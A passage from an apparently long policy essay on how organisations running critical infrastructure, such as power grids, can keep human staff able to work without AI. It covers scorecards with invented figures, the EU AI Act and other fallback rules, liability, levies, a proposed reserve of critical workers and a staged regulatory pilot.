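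The figures are approximate. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard that counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". The AI also assessed each conversation separately, and all came from one company's chatbot. Outsiders can't check the private conversations, and Anthropic has an interest in the results. But the researchers published their classification prompts, so other companies could run a similar study on their own users.

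The study does not measure institutional dependence. The researchers distinguish situational disempowerment from the loss of a skill, such as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By their definition, the supervisor in the invented control room may not be disempowered. She correctly believes that her staff can't balance the grid without the AI, and she leaves it on because she doesn't want people to lose their heating. Her beliefs, values and actions fit together, but she has no effective control.

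The study comes closest to measuring dependence in its findings on users who relied heavily on Claude in daily life. About a quarter of their conversations suggested that the user had no other working source of support. The study can't show how many hospitals or grid companies similarly lack a fallback.

### A scorecard for a control room

Suppose the grid company has enlarged its reserve to 25 operators, because 20 couldn't balance the grid by hand for long. It adopts a scorecard in year 1 and looks at it again in year 6. All the figures are invented.

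| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 6 | Threshold | Action if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.990% | 99.996% | None | None |
| Operating cost | 100 | 82 | None | None |
| Reserve operators who pass the unaided test | 23 | 14 | Below 21 | Retrain those who failed before winter |
| Planted errors caught in large orders | 60% | 38% | Below 50% | Lower the AI's order limit and add a second reviewer |
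| Correct orders overridden | 2% | 1% | Above 4% | Retrain supervisors using past orders |
| Slowest takeover in a drill | 25 minutes | 70 minutes | Over 30 minutes | Put reserve operators on every shift |
| Supply sustained for a week without AI | 90% | 60% | Below 75% | Give the AI no new tasks until a repeat drill succeeds |
| Senior hours a week on work AI can't do | 60 | 20 | Below 40 | Assign a senior and a junior to each unusual fault |
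| Rebuild time | 24 months | 40 months | Over 30 months | Bring back retired instructors |
| Neighbouring grids using the same AI model | 30% | 80% | Over 50% | Stop counting neighbours' staff as backup |
| New trainees a year | 4 | 1 | Below 3 | Recruit before making further staff cuts |

The company has crossed eight of its nine thresholds, but a board that saw only the first two rows would probably think the managers were doing well.

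Where it can, the company should base its thresholds on consequences. It needs 21 operators because balancing the grid by hand all week takes that many. It allows 30 minutes for a takeover because its fixed schedule can hold the grid for that long, and it needs 75% of normal supply to keep hospitals, water pumps and home heating running. The threshold for planted errors depends on how often the company can tolerate a serious mistake. The AI sends 500 large orders a year and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, so it sends a wrong one every two years on average. If supervisors catch half of these, one gets through every four years. At the year 6 catch rate, one would get through about every three years. The threshold for senior hours is only a judgement, and the company should revise it as it learns more.

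None of these actions turns the AI off. Turning it off in year 6 would leave the grid to a reserve with only 14 members who can run it. The company should rebuild its human capability first and limit the AI in ways that don't give people work they can no longer do. A lower order limit, for example, reduces the harm from a wrong order while the reserve retrains.

The trainee count would probably have given the earliest warning. If it fell below three in year 2, the other results might still have looked excellent, because the experienced operators hadn't left yet. A single bad drill is weaker evidence, since the crew may have had a bad day. The company could repeat the drill within a month before paying for extra shifts, but it should start recruiting as soon as the trainee count falls below three.

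A company can also game a threshold by moving it. If it lowered the pass mark for the unaided test from 80 to 65, perhaps 21 operators would pass again without being any more skilled. The company should therefore change the pass mark only if it can show that operators who score at the lower mark would still keep hospitals supplied with power. Somebody outside the company has to be able to insist on that evidence.

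### Early warnings of a tipping point

*The enrichment paradox* proposes watching for signs that human skill is about to collapse. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down, and they may also fluctuate more. If control-room operators' skill were close to collapse, their test scores might take longer to recover after a flu outbreak cancelled a month's practice, or vary more from one test to the next.

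These signs would be very hard to detect. Suppose a 10-point drop in the average score normally shrinks to about 6 points by the next quarterly test, but only to about 8 when the control room is closer to a tipping point. By a standard approximation, the company would need about 35 years of quarterly tests in each condition to tell the two conditions apart reliably. More frequent tests could provide data faster, but the extra practice would change the result.

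Fluctuations in scores are ambiguous too. Scores could vary more because the company had hired several beginners, which would be good news. They would be steady but low once every operator had forgotten how to balance the grid.

A tipping point may also arrive with little warning. In the paper's simulation, random fluctuations can push people into dependence earlier than the equations predict without them. In a real control room, the equivalent could be a supplier changing its product overnight or half of the instructors retiring in the same month.

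The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not its threshold, which it calls "a model-derived hypothesis". It tries to place real AI systems on its scale by dividing each system's exam and benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the estimated threshold of about 0.85. A less generous estimate of its bar exam result would lower this to 0.83, just below the threshold. Bar exam results are also a poor guide to when grid operators will lose their skills.

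To test the warning signs, researchers would need long records of unaided skill from organisations that collapsed into dependence and from similar ones that didn't. No such records seem to exist. Kulveit and colleagues call for early-warning indicators of harmful feedback between the economy, culture and politics, but list the thresholds for those indicators as an open research question.

The grid company can still measure recovery more simply, by recording how many days of practice an operator who fails her unaided test needs before she can pass it again. If operators needed three days in year 1 and need ten in year 6, their skills have become harder to restore, whether or not a tipping point exists. The company should then schedule practice more often, while it still has someone who can teach them.

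## Laws and institutions that preserve human capability

The hypothetical grid company could cross eight of the nine thresholds on its scorecard without breaking the European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI. The Act requires that people can monitor a system and stop it, but not that anyone can do its work once it is stopped.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" AI systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

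Few infrastructure AI systems may end up being classed as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for that category. The system must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its user must also be an organisation that the government has designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

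The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples in which an AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that forecasts electricity demand or warns a control centre of a coming outage is not. It also classes an AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes as not high-risk, while accepting that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Some examples are hard to tell apart. An AI that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check.

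In several examples, the Commission excludes a system because the infrastructure can function without it. That is usually true when a company installs the system, but it may no longer be true ten years later if nobody there has made a forecast by hand since. The exclusion therefore relies on a human fallback that the Act doesn't require anyone to maintain. A regulator could require companies to show every few years that they can still work without any system they have classified as excluded.

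High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to Legal 500, this is assessed by type and model, so a utility may be able to install another copy of an old model in 2029 and remain exempt. This gives companies a reason to install AI early and avoid redesigning it. Pendleton and colleagues see a precedent in the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

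### A duty to stop without a duty to prepare

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement concerns the state of the AI system, though a strict regulator might argue that an AI balancing a power grid can't halt safely unless something else takes over. Even then, the provider has no power to train the utility's staff.

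The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system. If the operator has reason to think the system may endanger health or safety, it must suspend its use. If these rules covered the invented company, they could oblige it to turn off the AI on that January evening, when nobody on the shift could hold the grid steady. The Act mentions backup plans elsewhere, but only as one way for a provider to make a system robust.

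The requirement that people overseeing an AI be competent could be demanding if regulators insisted on tests with planted errors, but it could also mean very little. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that companies asked about oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weaker still, because a provider could probably satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that authorities can enforce such awareness, and object that the Act concentrates on providers even though the context in which people work also causes the bias.

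The Act also exempts the listed critical-infrastructure uses from an assessment of their effects on people's rights, according to a 2024 chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Public bodies must complete this assessment before using other high-risk systems, and it must cover how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if a risk materialises.

### Rules that come closer to requiring a fallback

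Financial regulators have paid more attention to what happens when a supplier stops providing a service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan the move and test the plan. But a bank can meet this duty by arranging to replace one supplier's AI with another's, even if its staff couldn't assess a loan themselves. A plan to switch suppliers over six months also wouldn't help the bank keep working if the AI failed suddenly.

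The UK's regime for critical third parties lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then require that supplier to test its resilience and prepare for incidents. This addresses a danger that no single bank can manage, but it doesn't oblige any bank to keep people who can work without the supplier. Separate British rules make banks set the longest disruption they can tolerate in each important service and show that they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Because these rules specify a result, they are harder to satisfy with paperwork, though each bank still chooses the scenarios.

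North American grids have a more direct test. A long-standing NERC standard requires companies to be able to switch to a backup within two hours of losing a control centre, and to run the backup for at least two continuous hours every year. But a company could pass by running the same AI at the backup site, so passing doesn't show that its staff can run the grid without AI.

| Rule | Who acts and pays | Oversight of AI | Working fallback | Failure it addresses | How it could become a formality |
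|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Required by design | No | Systems that people can't understand or stop | A warning in the manual |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator | Required | No | Untrained or powerless overseers | A name on a chart |
| AI Act, systems outside the high-risk class | Nobody under these articles | No | No | None | |
| EU financial exit rules | Financial firm | No | A tested way to leave the supplier | Dependence on one supplier | A plan to buy a similar AI |
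| UK critical third parties | Designated supplier | No | Only for the supplier's own service | One failure that hits many banks | Tests of easy scenarios |
| UK rules for banks | Bank | No | Yes, by any method | Long interruptions | A generous definition of "tolerable" |
| NERC control-centre standard | Grid company | No | Yes, for two hours a year | Loss of a control centre | The same AI in another building |

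None of the rules in the table requires a company to show that its own people can run the service with the AI off. Regulators could add this requirement to the last two rules with fairly small changes, by making "the AI is unavailable at every site" one of the scenarios.

### The American position

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's oversight duties for infrastructure. ARI wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would give the sector a lead agency and a way to share threat information. It also wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines. ARI mainly worries that a flaw in one of a handful of models could spread to everything built on it. AI suppliers would do much of the work. Designation would help protect the AI that hospitals and utilities use, but might also make them more comfortable depending on it.

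SC Media's opinion column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns against a "compliance ceiling", where companies do no more than meet the official minimum. It calls for companies to plan for recovery as well as prevention. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for operational resilience to be a central aim of AI security policy. The report mostly covers attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, but a water plant equipped to keep running through such an attack would also be better prepared to lose its own AI.

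States regulate many utilities, so they can act without Congress, as New York did with its audit. A 2025 Montana law requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but they could write one without training anyone.

### Mandates, subsidies and liability

The company in the earlier example bears only a fifth of the losses from an outage, so it is 3.6 million a year better off without its reserve team, which costs 6 million. A government can remove that financial advantage in several ways.

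It could order the company to keep the team. A regulated utility would normally pass the cost on to its customers, which comes to 4 per year for each of 1.5 million households. Or it could pay the company a subsidy of at least 3.6 million. Taxpayers would then bear most of the cost and, unless the payment depended on test results, the company could take the money and let the team get out of practice.

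Liability would let the company decide for itself how to avoid paying damages, but it works only if the company can pay enough of them. The company would keep the team if it expected to bear at least half of the losses. If paying more than 300 million would bankrupt it, however, an outage that costs the public 700 million without the team would cost the company only 300 million, compared with 100 million with the team. At a 2% yearly chance of an outage, the team would save the company 4 million a year, which is less than the team costs. Even under full legal liability, the company would have enough reason to keep the team only if it could pay at least 400 million. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would have reason to test the team before setting the premium, but insurers may not want to cover a fault that hits all their customers at once.

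Liability is also a poor remedy for impatient managers, who may have changed jobs years before the lawsuit. A mandate with yearly tests would catch them sooner. When rivals hire away trained staff, a levy is a better fit. Suppose ten grid companies need 30 new operators a year between them, and each operator costs 200,000 to train. Each company pays 600,000 a year into a fund, which pays out 200,000 for every operator who passes an unaided test. A company that trains nobody therefore helps pay for training at the others. Tying payment to passing the test matters because employers are good at relabelling what they already do as training. Britain has had an apprenticeship levy since 2017, and employers have spent a good deal of it on management courses for existing staff.

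### A reserve of critical workers

RAND proposed a reserve force of critical workers in November 2026. The proposal combines funded training places, payments to keep experienced workers, written procedures, and a pool of people who recertify periodically and take part in drills. RAND compares the reserve to the National Guard, whose members train in peacetime for emergencies.

Forecasts of automation can leave a country short of trained people even if the automation never arrives, because students who believe them won't spend years qualifying and employers who believe them will close their training programmes. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them, and ten years later that advice looks premature. RAND argues that a long-term public commitment to keep certain human roles would reassure students, but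 it would reassure them much less if the next government could cancel it.

RAND says the reserve needs government coordination because markets are better at cutting costs than at keeping spare capacity, but it doesn't say how to divide the costs of the reserve. Electricity customers could reasonably pay, since they benefit. A poor town's water utility would probably need public money.

Reservists need employers who will release them, perhaps for two months, which is why American law protects the civilian jobs of National Guard members. A reserve of grid operators would need similar protection. Some reservists would also be unavailable in the emergency they trained for. The emergency clinicians RAND mentions, for example, probably already work in hospitals, and a pandemic would keep them there. The reserve should therefore count only people who would be free to serve, such as recently retired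 operators or engineers in a company's planning department.

The most obvious risk is that such a reserve exists only as a list of names. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* describes an "institutional mirage", in which a system seems well governed on paper but relies on staff and infrastructure that are often the first to fail under stress. Calling up a tenth of the reserve without warning, and recording how many arrive and can do the work, would show whether the reserve works.

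### Other proposals

RAND's reserve provides people, but other policies are better at showing when people have lost skills, reducing dependence on one supplier, or protecting citizens' ability to contest decisions.

| Proposal | Who acts, and what they must do | Who pays | Failure it addresses | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's reserve | Government and employers train, pay and drill a pool of workers | Undecided; customers or taxpayers | Too little spare skill | A list of names |
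| Agenda of Pendleton and colleagues | Governments and companies apply established risk practices before AI is embedded | Largely those building the systems | Reversing course later costs too much | Checks on equipment that ignore staff |
| Outage exercises | Regulator sets a minimum service; company provides it without AI | Customers | Nobody knows whether the fallback works | A scripted drill in May |
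| Training levy | Every company pays; those that train are paid back | The industry | Rivals poach trained staff | Relabelled courses |
| Supplier diversity | Regulator limits the share of customers who depend on one model | Customers, through higher prices | Common-cause failure | One model under two names |
| Public computing capacity | Government keeps computers and a tested model for emergencies | Taxpayers | A supplier or foreign government withdraws the AI | A model nobody has tried to start |
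| Expiry dates | AI's authority lapses unless the company shows that its staff can cope | Company, then customers | Authority that nobody reconsiders | Automatic renewal |
| Right to a human alternative | Organisation lets people ask for a human decision | Taxpayers or customers | People can't contest a decision | An official who copies the AI's answer |

Outage exercises seem the best place to start because they are fairly cheap and their results would help a regulator judge whether it needs any of the other measures. Pendleton and colleagues propose a broader agenda. They argue that current AI investment is large enough to cover the cost of resilience measures, but that the opportunity won't last. This is plausible for equipment, since a utility can add a separate controller cheaply while it is still building. But practice costs money every year, so it will still need funding after the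 building boom ends.

Supplier diversity can make a service less reliable on average. Suppose the best AI has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year and its rival has a 2% chance. If every grid uses the best one, the average customer has a 1% chance of being affected. If half of the grids must use the rival, this rises to 1.5%, but the chance that every grid is affected in the same year falls from 1% to 0.02%, if the failures are independent. The regulator must decide whether avoiding a national blackout justifies more regional ones. It often will, because regions that still have power can help the others.

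When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, public computing capacity would have helped a utility that depended on the model if the computers were in another country and held a model that the order didn't cover. Idle machines are expensive, so a government would probably let researchers use them and give utilities priority in an emergency. Each utility would need to run its software on the public machines at least once a year, and the supplier would have to agree in advance to leave a working copy.

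If the company's staff have lost their skills by the time the AI's authority expires, the regulator can't let it lapse without cutting off customers. The company should therefore prove its staff's ability well before the expiry date. If rebuilding the skills takes two years, a test two and a half years before expiry leaves time to train people. Expiring authority works best for a single task, such as line switching, which staff can take back without running the whole grid.

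A right to a human alternative suits decisions about individuals. EU data protection law already gives people a limited right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. At the invented benefits agency, 2% of the 4 million households might ask for a human decision each year, which makes 80,000 cases. If an official can handle 400 cases a year, this would keep 200 officials in regular practice, so the right would preserve skill as well as protect claimants. Few people would use the right if a human decision took nine months and the AI's took a minute.

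Niusha Shafiabady similarly proposes in *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* that people remain accountable for decisions in healthcare, justice, finance and public administration, and document their professional reasoning. An AI can write convincing reasons for an official to sign, so an inspector would sometimes have to ask the official to explain the decision in person. None of this helps electricity customers, who can't ask for power from a grid that people balance by hand.

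### Objections

Cutting back trees near power lines might prevent more blackouts than training a reserve team to work without AI. If spending 6 million on tree-cutting would prevent more losses than the team does, the company should do that first. The regulator should ask for this comparison, although companies will find it easier to count the blackouts that trees cause than to estimate those that an AI might cause.

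Rules can also lead to deaths by delaying a useful technology. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, recall that after the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept good medicines from patients. A similar delay could occur if a hospital had to train a full manual team before using an AI that finds more cancers. This is a good argument against requiring a fallback for everything. It is weaker where a company can use the AI from the first day while training its reserve staff, as it can on a power grid that still has experienced operators.

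Large companies may come to like these rules, because a uniform mandate could push small utilities to sell to them. A team that costs 6 million works out to 4 per household for a company with 1.5 million households, but 120 per household for one with 50,000. Several small utilities could share a team, which would work if one of them lost its AI but not if they all lost it at once, because the team can be in only one control room at a time. Small companies may therefore need a simpler minimum service or a subsidy. Professions can also capture the rules if the people who set the test profit when few candidates pass.

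Industry groups often warn that regulation will drive AI development to countries with fewer rules, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note. This is a serious concern for a country that wants to attract AI developers, but it matters much less for rules on companies that use AI to run infrastructure, because a city's water utility can't move abroad. A small country could still lose an AI supplier if it demanded special access to the supplier's model. Banks can move some of their work, and armies face rivals who may accept more risk, so those sectors are harder for one country to regulate alone.

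A tested fallback would be useful against storms and cyberattacks even if the danger regulators are preparing for never arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to drastic intervention, also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. RAND (2026), in a March paper on resilience as the central aim of AI policy, is more critical of delay and argues that a wait-and-see approach has left institutions no better able to withstand shocks. Starting with a pilot is consistent with both positions, as long as the skills it is meant to study still exist when it ends.

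### From a pilot to a binding rule

Suppose one country's electricity regulator oversees 12 grid companies that are all beginning to use AI for balancing. It could proceed like this.

| When | What the regulator does | Evidence it needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | Asks each company which tasks its AI does and who could take over; forbids companies to disband their last manual teams | At least one automated task whose loss would cause intolerable harm |
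| Months 7 to 12 | Sends outside examiners to test operators without AI and to time a takeover at each company | Some companies can't provide the minimum service, or their staff are close to losing the ability |
| Years 2 and 3 | Pays six companies, chosen at random, to hold practice sessions every three months | Practice improves unaided performance, and costs less than the losses it should prevent |
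| Year 4 | Publishes the results, holds full-day drills and consults on a rule | Test scores predict how crews do in the drills, and small companies can comply |
| Year 5 | Makes the rule binding | Yearly results, including any harm that practice caused |
| Year 10 | Lets the rule expire unless it can justify renewal | Companies' skills have held up, and would probably have declined without the rule |

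Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of oversight and match them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. The regulator should use similar criteria for its first list but apply them to individual tasks instead of whole sectors, because a single grid company has some tasks that need constant oversight and others that need almost none.

The ban on disbanding manual teams comes before there is much evidence for it. If the pilot finds that nobody needed the teams, each company will have wasted up to 24 million over four years. But the regulator can lift the ban in a day, whereas rebuilding a lost team would take at least two years. The ban should end automatically after year 4 so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect.

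Random selection gives the regulator the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked, but twelve companies is a small sample. If their pass rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, comparing six with six would reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 points or more. Comparing each company's results with its own earlier tests would make the trial more sensitive. No clear benefit could mean either that practice doesn't work or that the trial was too small, so the regulator should extend the trial before dropping the idea.

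A binding rule could require each company to be able to supply hospitals, water pumps and home heating for a week without its AI, starting within 30 minutes of a failure. Outside examiners would check this once a year without warning, using a long drill in mild weather and a simulated drill for January conditions. A company that failed could not give its AI any new tasks until it passed, and would have to show the regulator how it planned to retrain its staff. Fines should be limited to companies that fail repeatedly or hide their results, because a large fine for a first failure would encourage everyone to make the test easier.

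The regulator will need examiners who can tell a good crew from a bad one. At first it can hire retired operators who ran the grid by hand, but after 15 or 20 years none will be left. It should start recruiting examiners from the companies' reserve teams well before then, and test those examiners too.
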